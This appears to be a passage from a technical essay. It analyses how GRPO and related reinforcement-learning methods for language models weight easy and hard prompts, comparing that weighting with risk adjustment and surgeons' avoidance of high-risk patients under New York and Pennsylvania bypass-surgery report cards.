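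Giving extra weight only to hard prompts requires a change to the formula. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse one change, which multiplies GRPO's update by the share of attempts that failed. The difficulty weight then becomes √((1 − p)/p), which is about 4.4 at a success rate of 5%, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. The prioritised sampling used to train the model Kimi k1.5 draws prompts with many failures more often, and they show that this has effectively the same result.

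### Small groups weaken the effect

The weight of 4.6 assumes very large groups, but trainers often use groups of eight or sixteen attempts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sampled group, which is at least 0.33 in a group of eight with at least one success and one failure. The division therefore multiplies an advantage by at most about three, compared with exactly two in an evenly split group.

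Bay and Yearick calculate the average update over all possible groups in the simplified model with one parameter per prompt. With eight attempts, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets 54% of the update it would get in a very large group, while a prompt with a 50% success rate gets 93%. Multiplying these shares by the large-group weights gives effective difficulty weights of about 2.5 and 1.9, so the hard prompt's weight falls from 2.3 times the middling prompt's to 1.3 times. To get 95% of the large-group update, the trainer needs 11 attempts at the middling prompt and 69 at the hard one.

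Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the error they found in the advantages of mixed groups but does not remove it.

### Why other papers find too little weight on the extremes

In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) also criticise GRPO for a "difficulty bias", but they describe the opposite effect, in which it gives "disproportionately small weights to questions that are either too easy or too hard".

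Both descriptions are correct, but they refer to different parts of the same formula. Liu and colleagues consider how much a gain in success rate counts, so their weight is the factor in front of ∇p, which is largest when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. Li and colleagues consider how strongly training separates right from wrong attempts, so their weight is the factor in front of s₊ − s₋, which is √(p(1 − p)) and is largest at 50%. On a prompt the model nearly always fails, a push of a given strength towards the correct attempts changes the success rate very little, so even a small push can put a large weight on each point of improvement.

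In the one-parameter model, s₊ − s₋ always equals 1, and the size of the update equals Li and colleagues' weight. The table gives both quantities for large groups. Its last row shows a variant of GRPO without the factor √(p(1 − p)), which Li and colleagues tested. Under Thrampoulidis and colleagues' general formula, this variant's objective is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

| Method | Objective | Difficulty weight at p = 0.05 | Difficulty weight at p = 0.5 | Size of update at p = 0.05 | Size of update at p = 0.5 |
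|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| GRPO without the factor | log(p/(1 − p)) | 21 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The hard prompt's update is 19% as large as the middling prompt's under Dr. GRPO, 44% as large under GRPO and equally large under the variant. Whichever quantity is used, dividing by the standard deviation moves weight towards the extremes. Measured by the ratios between prompts, Dr. GRPO worsens the imbalance that Li and colleagues object to, though they say it lessens it. Its curve is flatter in absolute terms, but the trainer sets the overall size of the updates through the learning rate, so only the ratios matter.

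Individual advantages can also be misleading. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages sum to G in every mixed group, whether the split is lopsided or even. *What Broke & Why* uses a group split seven to one to explain why GRPO gives lopsided groups larger advantages than even ones. This is true only of the one attempt that differs from the rest, whose advantage has a size of 2.65, compared with 1 for every attempt in an evenly split group. The other seven advantages have a size of 0.38, and the average size across the lopsided group is 0.66.

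Li and colleagues tested their variant on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. During ordinary GRPO training, many questions had success rates near 0 or 1, so the choice of weight affected much of the data. Without the weighting factor, the share of questions the model always answered correctly rose faster, and the share it never answered correctly fell further. This supports their view that GRPO can miss opportunities to learn from very easy and very hard questions. However, these are the outcomes that a log-odds objective favours most, and they don't show what happened to questions in between. Li and colleagues' complete method, DisCO, scored 7% higher than GRPO on average over six benchmarks, but it also changes how training limits the size of updates, so the gain can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

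### How much weight moves on real problems

The practical effect depends on how many prompts are very easy or very hard for the model. Bay and Yearick estimated it from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that lists how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%.

In calculations using the one-parameter model with large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 13.9% of the total size of the updates without division by the standard deviation, and 24.7% with it. The share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% fell from 22.8% to 17.5%.

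These figures are calculated as if s₊ − s₋ were equally large for every problem, which may not be true of a language model. They also describe one model at one moment, and success rates change during training. Group size matters even more. In a simulated training run with eight attempts per prompt, the division raised the share of the extreme prompts from 14.3% to 17.0%, a much smaller shift than in the figures above.

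The simulation covered 6,000 prompts, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. It used the one-parameter model instead of a language model, so nothing learned on one prompt affected another. Bay and Yearick ran 150 training steps with each of three methods and followed the quarter of prompts that had been hardest at the start:

- With GRPO, the average success rate on these prompts reached 99%.
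- With Dr. GRPO, it reached 88%.
- With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces groups with identical rewards by sampling new ones, it rose fastest. This took 3.5 times as many samples.

GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ in the direction the formula predicts. But GRPO's updates are larger at every success rate, and about twice as large on evenly split prompts, so at the same learning rate some of its lead would come from taking bigger steps. The simulation also can't show whether the benefit of extra weight on hard prompts outweighs any harm to other prompts. Each prompt has its own parameter, so helping one never harms another, and all three methods would eventually solve every prompt that ever gives them a signal. Bay and Yearick list a full training run with a language model as the natural next test.

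### The case for dividing: a longer step on flat ground

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way to choose the size of each step. A gradient gives the slope at the model's current position, but the slope changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot if the slope changes quickly, and a short step wastes time if it changes slowly. A standard rule therefore makes the step size inversely proportional to the curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes.

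In the one-parameter model, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat near 0 and 1, so long steps are safe there. Ge and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a simple class of models. They show that a prompt's curvature at the current position is at most proportional to its reward variance, p(1 − p). They can guarantee only a looser limit, proportional to the standard deviation, over the whole distance one update might cover. Dividing the gradient by the standard deviation therefore approximates the standard rule, with a separate step size for each prompt.

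Their theorem compares GRPO with the same method without the division. It gives GRPO a better guaranteed rate of convergence under these conditions:

- Each question has exactly one correct answer.
- The trainer knows the exact gradient and reward variance for each prompt. In practice, trainers estimate both from a few attempts.
- The model is log-linear, which means that it scores each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features and turns the scores into probabilities.
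- Prompts do not interfere, so an update on one prompt leaves the model's answers to all the others unchanged.
- The average standard deviation of rewards within a prompt, taken over all prompts and training steps, is below 0.4.

A single prompt meets the last condition only if its success rate is below 20% or above 80%. The guaranteed gain is therefore largest when most prompts have success rates near 0% or 100%. This gain comes from comparing two worst-case limits, so GRPO may not be faster in a particular run even if its limit is lower.

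The condition about interference explains why Liu and colleagues can see the division as a bias while Ge and colleagues see it as a benefit. If prompts never interfere, the trainer can improve each of them separately, and a larger weight on one only makes it improve sooner. When prompts share parameters, a larger weight can also determine which one improves at another's expense, as in the example with success rates of 5% and 50%. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts barely overlapped at the start of training on GSM8K but became increasingly coupled as it went on, so the defence of the division is strongest early in training.

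Their new method, IS-GRPO, avoids the conflict by picking prompts in proportion to their standard deviation while still dividing by it. A prompt with half the standard deviation of another gets twice the weight each time it is picked but is picked half as often, so the two effects cancel. The average update points in the same direction as the gradient of the plain success rate. Ge and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for this method that holds even if prompts interfere with one another.

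### Ge and colleagues' tests

Ge and colleagues also trained language models, with eight attempts per prompt. They found a moderate correlation (0.41) between curvature and reward variance measured at the same point in training, and essentially none when the two were measured at different points. This fits the idea that a useful step size has to change during training.

They then compared three ways of scaling the advantages: by each prompt's standard deviation, by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and not at all. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned at the same pace under all three for the first 100 steps. By step 300, per-prompt scaling was ahead of no scaling by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and about 7 on hard ones. The gap later narrowed but did not close. Per-prompt scaling also finished ahead of batch scaling.

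The results for a model with seven billion parameters were mixed. After training on the harder levels of MATH, scaling by prompt again did best on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, though this was a single run. Ge and colleagues also trained on all levels of MATH, most of which the model could already solve, and repeated this experiment three times. The final results for the three kinds of scaling differed by no more than the normal variation between runs, with IS-GRPO slightly ahead.

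Ge and colleagues suggest that scaling by prompt needs the prompts that still provide a signal to vary in difficulty, and that few prompts with a signal remained in the second experiment. That is plausible, but it means the theorem's numerical condition is not enough to predict a benefit. They checked the average standard deviation in an IS-GRPO run with the larger model, and it was well below 0.4 for most of that run. An earlier abstract by Ge, Yin and colleagues, with the same title, claimed more confidently that GRPO "reliably stabilizes" training. The 2026 paper reports benefits only in some phases, which fits the evidence better.

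### Other comparisons and current practice

The largest comparison by far comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), whose study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per prompt, and tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training. Scaling by prompt, scaling by batch and no scaling all performed similarly. They chose scaling by batch because they considered it theoretically sound and it did marginally better.

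They later started from their best recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 hours each. Most of these changes, including the change in scaling, had little effect on the final accuracy and mainly affected how quickly training reached it. Their best recipe stops using a prompt once the model's success rate on it reaches 90%. This removes many of the easy prompts to which GRPO would give extra weight, so the later test may understate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on unfiltered data.

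*Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a similar comparison, in which the three options did not differ significantly in test performance or in the growth of answer length. The developers chose to scale over a minibatch (a small set of prompts that share one update) because of the concern about easy and hard questions. Like scaling by batch, this gives all the prompts in an update the same divisor, which keeps updates at a steady size without changing the prompts' relative weights.

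In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found larger differences when they trained models with four and eight billion parameters on separate sets of easy and hard mathematics problems. Subtracting each prompt's own mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch clearly outperformed dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation. Ge and colleagues found the reverse on GSM8K. The two teams used different models and data, and neither result settles which method is better in general.

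Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested training without dividing by the standard deviation. On easy problems, this made training more stable and more effective. The model soon answered almost all of these problems correctly, which made the standard deviation very small, so dividing by it would have made the updates too large. On hard problems, where rewards continued to vary, removing the division made little difference. Their description indicates that they removed a standard deviation calculated over the batch, so the test shows the danger of dividing by a very small number but doesn't test GRPO's separate weight for each prompt.

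All these comparisons focus on average accuracy, which is the wrong measure for detecting a shift in which difficulties training favours. Two methods could have the same average even if one did better on the hardest problems and the other on problems of medium difficulty. A direct test would report gains separately for each starting success rate, in a language model whose prompts compete for the same parameters. Ge and colleagues come closest with their easy and hard problems, where dividing by the standard deviation helped more on the hard ones.

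Developers have not settled on one rule. Ge and colleagues (2026) still call GRPO the de facto standard. But Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Dr. GRPO and left out the division when they trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models to write software, as they report in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*. The larger model has about a trillion parameters. They used 16 attempts per task and kept only groups with both successes and failures. Their experiments test a new way to reward cleaner code and do not compare scaling rules, so they show that training at this scale works without the division, but not whether it works better.

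### Would a hospital want this weighting?

Risk adjustment has no such weighting. Preventing one death lowers a surgeon's observed deaths by one and leaves the expected number unchanged, whether the patient was low-risk or high-risk. Lowering the risk of death by one percentage point therefore counts equally for every patient. In this respect, Dr. GRPO and RLOO are closer to risk adjustment than GRPO is.

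In California's figures, a patient in the lowest-risk tenth had about a 0.3% chance of dying, and one in the highest-risk tenth about 10.7%. If both die, observed minus expected deaths is 0.997 for the first patient and 0.893 for the second. Dividing each difference by the patient's standard deviation gives about 18 and 2.9, so the low-risk patient's death would count more than six times as much. Surgeons would improve their scores most by making the safest operations slightly safer, which programmes that want doctors to accept very ill patients have no reason to reward. GRPO gives extra weight to hard prompts as well only because a model, unlike a heart surgeon, often faces cases in which failure is nearly certain.

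Hospital statistics account for random variation only at a later stage, through the confidence intervals behind California's ratings. These intervals affect how much confidence to place in a hospital's overall result, but they don't make one patient's survival count for more than another's.

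## Do the hardest tasks count at all?

A hard prompt counts in training only when at least one attempt in its group succeeds. A group whose attempts all fail or all succeed provides no training signal. The average updates worked out above already include such groups, so they don't by themselves lower a hard prompt's weight. But a model may never solve its hardest prompts during a training run, and many trainers remove those prompts before training starts.

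### How many groups are silent?

All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all get the same result is about 66%. This is the chance of eight failures (0.95⁸), since eight successes in a row almost never happen. For a prompt the model solves half the time, the chance of eight identical results is under 1%. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses this difference to choose prompts. It predicts their difficulty before the model has made any attempts and prefers those of medium difficulty.

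Larger groups help, but not enough for the hardest prompts. With 64 attempts, the prompt with a 5% success rate gives no training signal in less than 4% of groups, but a prompt with a success rate of one in a thousand still gives none in 94% of groups.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the solve rates recorded in Big-Math. They estimate that 59% of prompts would be silent with four attempts, 44% with eight, 32% with sixteen and 17% with 64. These figures include easy prompts as well as hard ones. Bay and Yearick describe 11.2% of the problems as silent at any group size, because all 64 recorded attempts had the same result. That is too pessimistic, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

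*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct reason to think that many silent prompts are solvable. In its experiments, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 26.5% of the problems in one attempt, but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses at the final answer.

### Replacing the prompt or trying it again

Silent groups waste computation. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this through dynamic sampling. The trainer draws more prompts than it needs, discards every silent group, and keeps drawing until the batch contains only mixed groups, which have at least one success and one failure. A trainer could instead keep the same prompt and sample new groups for it until one is mixed. The two procedures give hard prompts different weights.

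Write m(x) for the probability that a group at prompt x is mixed, and u(x) for the average update from one group, counting silent groups as zero. Only mixed groups contribute, so the average update from a mixed group is u(x)/m(x). As before, D(x) is how often the trainer draws the prompt. With DAPO, a prompt fills places in the batch in proportion to D(x)m(x), so its average contribution is proportional to

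D(x) m(x) · u(x)/m(x) = D(x) u(x)

Dynamic sampling doesn't change the balance between hard and easy prompts, because it increases the average update by the same factor for all of them. Hard prompts reach the batch less often, but each of their mixed groups moves the success rate by more, and the two effects cancel. If 44% of groups would have produced no update, the average update becomes about 1.8 times as large.

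If the trainer repeats the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, every prompt drawn contributes, and the average contribution is D(x)u(x)/m(x). With eight attempts per group, this triples the weight of prompts with a 5% or 95% success rate and leaves the weight of a 50% prompt almost unchanged. These changes are the same with or without division by the standard deviation.

Xiong and colleagues argue that DAPO biases training towards a narrow band of middling prompts. The groups in its batches do have this bias. If the trainer draws a prompt with a 5% success rate as often as one with a 50% success rate, only a quarter of the mixed groups come from the harder prompt. But ordinary GRPO learns from the same mixture of groups, so using DAPO instead doesn't change how much hard prompts count. The simulated "DAPO" that helped the hardest prompts so quickly in Bay and Yearick's experiment seems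 to have resampled the same prompts, so that result may not apply to DAPO as published.

Yu and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, using 16 attempts per prompt, and added their techniques one at a time. The last, dynamic sampling, raised the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 42% to 50%. It required more attempts per step but fewer steps, and total training time hardly changed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with eight attempts per prompt didn't improve accuracy and took substantially more computation. It explains this by saying that the filter can remove the correct answers and leave the inferior ones. That doesn't fit DAPO, which keeps or discards whole groups, but the result is still a reason not to expect an eight-point gain in every setting.

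Reinforce-Ada keeps sampling answers to the same prompt. Its most accurate version stops when it has enough right and wrong answers, or after 32 attempts, and then trains on four of them. On four models, this raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points over GRPO with four attempts. Much of that gain comes from sampling more. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Reinforce-Ada scored 47.6%, GRPO with 16 attempts scored 47.3%, and DAPO scored 45.9%. Each Reinforce-Ada training step took 2.8 times as long as a step of GRPO with four attempts on that model, and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter model.

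### Removing hard tasks before training

Trainers often screen prompts in advance, and this does reduce the weight of the hardest ones. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes such a screen for models that operate desktop software and websites, where each attempt is long and expensive. Before reinforcement learning, the developers run the model at least five times on each candidate task and keep only those with varying outcomes. With five runs, a task that the model solves 5% of the time has a 77% chance of being excluded because every run fails. It then stays out unless the developers test it again, even if the model later becomes able to solve it.

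The table shows the factor by which each procedure multiplies a prompt's expected weight at the start of training, assuming groups of eight in training and exactly five attempts in the screen.

| Procedure | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep silent groups, or replace them with other prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the same prompt until its group is mixed | 12.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
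| Screen once and drop prompts with uniform results | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.94 |

Even Xiong and colleagues, whose method is meant to recover hard prompts, first removed every problem that the untrained model failed in all 16 attempts. A problem with a 5% success rate has a 44% chance of being removed this way. They also removed problems that the model solved more than six times in 16.

NorthCUA's developers have another use for very hard tasks, at an earlier stage. When ordinary runs leave a task unsolved, an agent can turn its findings from failed attempts into written instructions for the next attempt, or resume from a saved point partway through the task. Runs that then complete the task can become demonstrations for the model to imitate. The model can therefore still learn from hard tasks, though not through group-relative advantages.

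Screening is a form of case selection done by the trainer rather than the model, so it gives the model no reason to avoid hard tasks. But it leaves the model with little or no practice on them, much as a surgeon would gain no experience with the sickest patients if the hospital sent them elsewhere.

### Do correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit?

Yang and colleagues argue that even when a hard prompt produces a mixed group, its correct answers get too little credit, and that wrong answers to easy prompts get too little penalty. Their theorem concerns the average baseline in mixed groups, which is

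E[group mean | mixed] = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

In mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, the group mean is on average higher than the true success rate p when p is below one half, and lower when p is above it. If p is below 1/G, where G is the group size, the mean is too high in every mixed group, because each has at least one success and so its mean is at least 1/G.

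With a 5% success rate and eight attempts, the average baseline in mixed groups is 0.149, about three times the true rate. The table uses Yang and colleagues' formulas to show how this affects the advantages when they are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Attempt at the 5% prompt | True success rate as baseline | Group mean, mixed groups only | Group mean, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.95 | +0.83 | +0.83 |
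| Wrong | −0.05 | −0.145 | −0.044 |

A correct attempt gets less than 0.95 because the group mean includes the attempt's own reward. As shown earlier, this multiplies the RLOO advantage by (G − 1)/G on every prompt. Here that factor is 7/8, which reduces 0.95 to 0.83. The shortfall disappears with RLOO. Selecting mixed groups doesn't cause it, because a correct attempt at this prompt is in a mixed group unless all eight attempts succeed, which is very unlikely.

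Selecting mixed groups does make the penalty for wrong attempts almost three times too large on this prompt. But wrong attempts in silent groups get no penalty, so the average over all groups is −0.044, again 7/8 of the value in the first column. On a prompt with a 95% success rate, the same figures apply with right and wrong exchanged.

The theorem is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that training neglects hard prompts, because the error averages zero over all groups, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Discarding silent groups, as DAPO does, doesn't affect this, because the relative weights stay the same.

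### Yang and colleagues' correction

Their remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy over recent batches. It then multiplies each advantage by

λ · exp(± |group mean − C|)

The sign is positive for correct answers to prompts harder than C and for wrong answers to easier prompts, and negative otherwise. The constant λ is the same for every prompt, and values of 1.3 and 1.5 worked best. For example, if C is 0.5, λ is 1.3 and one attempt in eight succeeds, the correct attempt's advantage is multiplied by 1.89 and each wrong attempt's by 0.89.

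HA-DW changes the objective as well as compensating for small groups. In a very large group, the group mean equals the true success rate, leaving no error to correct, but HA-DW still changes the weights. Multiplying the advantages of correct answers by a and those of wrong answers by b multiplies the prompt's weight by (1 − p)a + pb. With C at 0.5, a prompt with a success rate of 1/8 or 7/8 gains 36% in weight relative to one at 1/2. Part of HA-DW's effect is therefore to favour both extremes, as GRPO's arcsine weighting does.

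HA-DW did improve results. Yang and colleagues trained models on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight attempts at each, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average from 46.5% to 48.7% for a four-billion-parameter model, from 49.6% to 52.5% for an eight-billion-parameter one, and from 25.7% to 27.1% for a smaller Llama model. In five repeated runs of the four-billion-parameter model, the gain was statistically significant on every benchmark. On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, accuracy rose 3.4 points on the hardest two of five difficulty levels and changed little on the others.

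Other results from the same model suggest that correcting the error in mixed groups isn't the main reason for the gain:

- Doubling the group size to 16 more than halves the error in the baseline at a success rate of 5%, but it raised GRPO's average only to 47.0%.
- With λ at 1.0, HA-DW scored 47.4%. More than half of the gain therefore depends on a constant that treats hard and easy prompts alike. A fairer comparison would also multiply plain GRPO's advantages by 1.3.

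The extra weight helps less when the checker makes mistakes. When Yang and colleagues reversed the rewards on some hard prompts, HA-DW's lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

### Dividing by the success rate

Other methods openly give hard prompts more weight. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), for example, adds to DAPO a larger advantage for correct answers on hard prompts. The simplest rule comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a method called MaxRL. It divides by the group mean where GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

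Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group mean) = Rᵢ / (group mean) − 1

A correct attempt gets +3 if two of eight attempts succeed, but only +0.33 if six do. A wrong attempt gets −1 in both cases. Each score is the attempt's reward divided by the group's average reward, minus 1. The division gives an observed-to-expected ratio for a single attempt. Hospital statisticians, however, divide a surgeon's total observed deaths by the total expected, rather than dividing separately for each patient.

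With very large groups, MaxRL maximises the average of log p instead of p. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so the difficulty weight is 1/p, which is 20 at a success rate of 5%, 2 at 50% and 1.05 at 95%. Unlike GRPO's weight, it favours only hard prompts. Raising one prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% increases the objective as much as raising another's from 50% to 100%.

With a limited number of attempts, the weight can't rise that far. The derivation uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k − 1) ∇p. Expanding the logarithm gives

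∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that MaxRL's average update with G attempts equals the first G − 1 terms exactly. Adding up their weights gives

w(p) = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(G − 2) = (1 − (1 − p)^(G − 1)) / p

With eight attempts, the weight at a 5% success rate is therefore 6, and no prompt's weight can exceed 7. With 64 attempts, the weight at 5% is 19, close to the full value of 20, but at 1% it is 47, less than half the full value of 100. More attempts make RLOO's estimate less noisy without changing its objective, whereas in MaxRL they also move the objective closer to log p. *RL2ML* (2026) builds on this exact match between the objective and the estimate.

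### Learning from groups with no success

MaxRL ignores groups in which every attempt fails. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tests a rule that uses the same division but keeps these groups. The rule gives every failed attempt an advantage of −1, even when no attempt in the group succeeds.

Pushing the model away from its failures helps on average, because making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely. But it doesn't steer the model toward any particular alternative. Groups with no success also add little to MaxRL's weighting. With eight attempts, including them extends the sum above by one term, which raises the weight at a 5% success rate from 6.0 to 6.7. The MaxRL paper tried both versions and found that leaving these groups out worked better.

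### When extra weight helps

The benefit seems to depend on how weak the model is at the start. Heckel and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into an equation that produces a target number, using 16 attempts per prompt. The model's initial success rate was about 2.5%. All methods reached about 74% after 150 to 200 steps, and RLOO and GRPO levelled off there. Rules that favoured hard prompts continued to about 80%, and three runs of the rule described above gave similar results. A rule that favoured easy prompts just as strongly also stopped at about 74%, so it seems to matter which prompts get the extra weight. The rules favouring hard prompts also did better on GSM8K, again with a model whose initial success rate was low (below 2%).

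The advantage disappeared in two experiments with models that had already learned to reason from worked examples. These models started with success rates of 30% and 40% and ended at 50% and 55%, with no meaningful difference between the weightings. Hard prompts are less of a problem for such models.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports larger benefits. MaxRL outperformed GRPO and RLOO in every setting tested, and on mathematics it used attempts after training up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO. That figure assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the correct answer from many attempts. The measure also favours MaxRL, whose objective explicitly rewards at least one success in several attempts. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on questions it generates itself, also divides by the mean. Its early runs showed no large or consistent difference from dividing by the standard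 deviation, but they were not a controlled comparison.

Extra weight on hard prompts can also lower accuracy on other prompts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as shifting probability between solution strategies that many prompts share. It proves that once strategies specialise in different prompts, any update that raises the average success rate must lower the success rate on some prompt. If success rates fall on the hardest prompts, the trained model does worse than the original when both get many attempts, because only the hardest prompts remain unsolved after that many attempts. The best weighting therefore depends partly on whether users will take the model's first answer or can check many.

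## How well does risk adjustment stop doctors avoiding hard cases?

Risk adjustment reduces the reward for avoiding hard cases but doesn't remove it. If a patient's extra risk appears in the records, turning that patient away lowers the surgeon's predicted deaths as much as it lowers actual deaths on average, so the surgeon can expect no gain. But the surgeon can expect to gain by turning away a patient who is sicker than the records show. Researchers still disagree about how often surgeons did this after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery.

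Many surgeons have said that they avoid risky patients. In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, which Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), describes a survey in which 66% of New York surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published results for bypass surgery but not for operations on torn aortas. Surgeons who disliked the report cards had a reason to stress the harm, so these surveys alone don't show that their patients changed.

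### New York and Pennsylvania compared with other states

New York's hospital death rates first appeared in December 1990. Surgeons' rates followed a year later, after the newspaper *Newsday* sued for them (Zhang 2011, *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*). Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Dranove and colleagues compared these two states with the rest of the country, before and after publication. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, covering about 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients between 1987 and 1994.

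One study of report cards tested whether surgeons were choosing healthier patients. It measured illness by how much hospitals had been paid for each patient in the year before admission, a figure that did not come from the report cards. It compared bypass patients with heart attack patients, whom surgeons could not choose. Bypass surgery is usually planned, and a surgeon can decline it. A heart attack is an emergency, and the patient usually stays at the first hospital they reach, so these patients show how the health of heart patients in general was changing.

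The table shows how average hospital spending in the year before admission changed between 1990 and 1994, after inflation.

| | Bypass patients | Heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | −7.0% | +8.5% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | −1.6% | +8.6% |
| All states except New York and Pennsylvania | +0.1% | +9.4% |

The health of heart attack patients changed similarly everywhere, but bypass patients in the two report-card states became healthier. After controlling for national trends and lasting differences between states, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by between 3.7% and 5.3%.

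The report cards also changed which hospitals treated the sickest patients. Heart attack patients within the same hospital became more similar in severity, and teaching hospitals took on more of the severe cases. Among bypass patients, severity stayed about the same at teaching hospitals but fell by 10 to 20% at other hospitals. Dranove and colleagues count this matching of patients to hospitals as a benefit, because very ill patients probably gain the most from a good hospital.

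A heart attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. All of the increase was among healthier patients, meaning those who had not been in hospital during the previous year. Sicker patients had about as many bypass operations as before, but their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points, from about 9%. Angioplasty is a less invasive treatment in which a doctor widens the artery from inside. Treatment also tended to start later.

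Sicker patients then did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points (the average rate for all heart attack patients was about 9%), and their second heart attacks rose by about half a point. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one of two versions of the analysis. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure, and hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the first few years.

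The evidence for a shift towards healthier bypass patients is stronger than the evidence that sicker patients were harmed. Sicker patients lost fewer than two angioplasties per hundred and almost no bypass operations, yet they had two more readmissions per hundred, which is more than one extra readmission for every missing procedure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals also changed their care in ways that don't appear in the data, but something unrelated to report cards could also have changed in the two states. The figures are easier to believe when Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey are the only comparison states. Per hundred, sicker patients then lost about three procedures and had about 1.5 more readmissions.

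### Studies that found no harm

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, also used Medicare records and reached a much more favourable conclusion. The share of elderly New Yorkers who had bypass surgery out of state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992, when it should have risen if the state's surgeons had been turning patients away. Elderly heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to have the operation. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationwide.

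Dranove and colleagues also found that deaths fell, by about one percentage point, when they looked only at people who had bypass surgery. They attribute the fall to the choice of healthier patients, which lowers the death rate even if surgeons operate no better. Data on completed operations can distinguish this effect from better surgery only if the risk adjustment is complete, which is the point in dispute.

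Peterson and colleagues' figures on access are harder to dismiss, because they include people who might have needed surgery, not only those who had it. But an average can rise while the sickest patients lose out, and Dranove and colleagues report nearly that pattern. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum cite a 1996 study by Omoigui and colleagues, which found that a larger share of New York's high-risk patients left the state after the report cards began. Peterson and colleagues' data also end in 1992, only a year after surgeons' individual rates came out. According to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, Peterson and colleagues warned that surgeons might have changed their practice since then.

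It is also unclear how much of New York's improvement the report cards caused. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) compared the state with Massachusetts, which published no such results, and found no significant difference in how much deaths fell between 1990 and 1992. Some evidence that report cards helped comes from Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, which followed Medicare patients in several regions from 1994 to 1999. New Jersey was the only region to start a programme in those years and the only one where the trend in risk-adjusted deaths stood out, with a significant fall.

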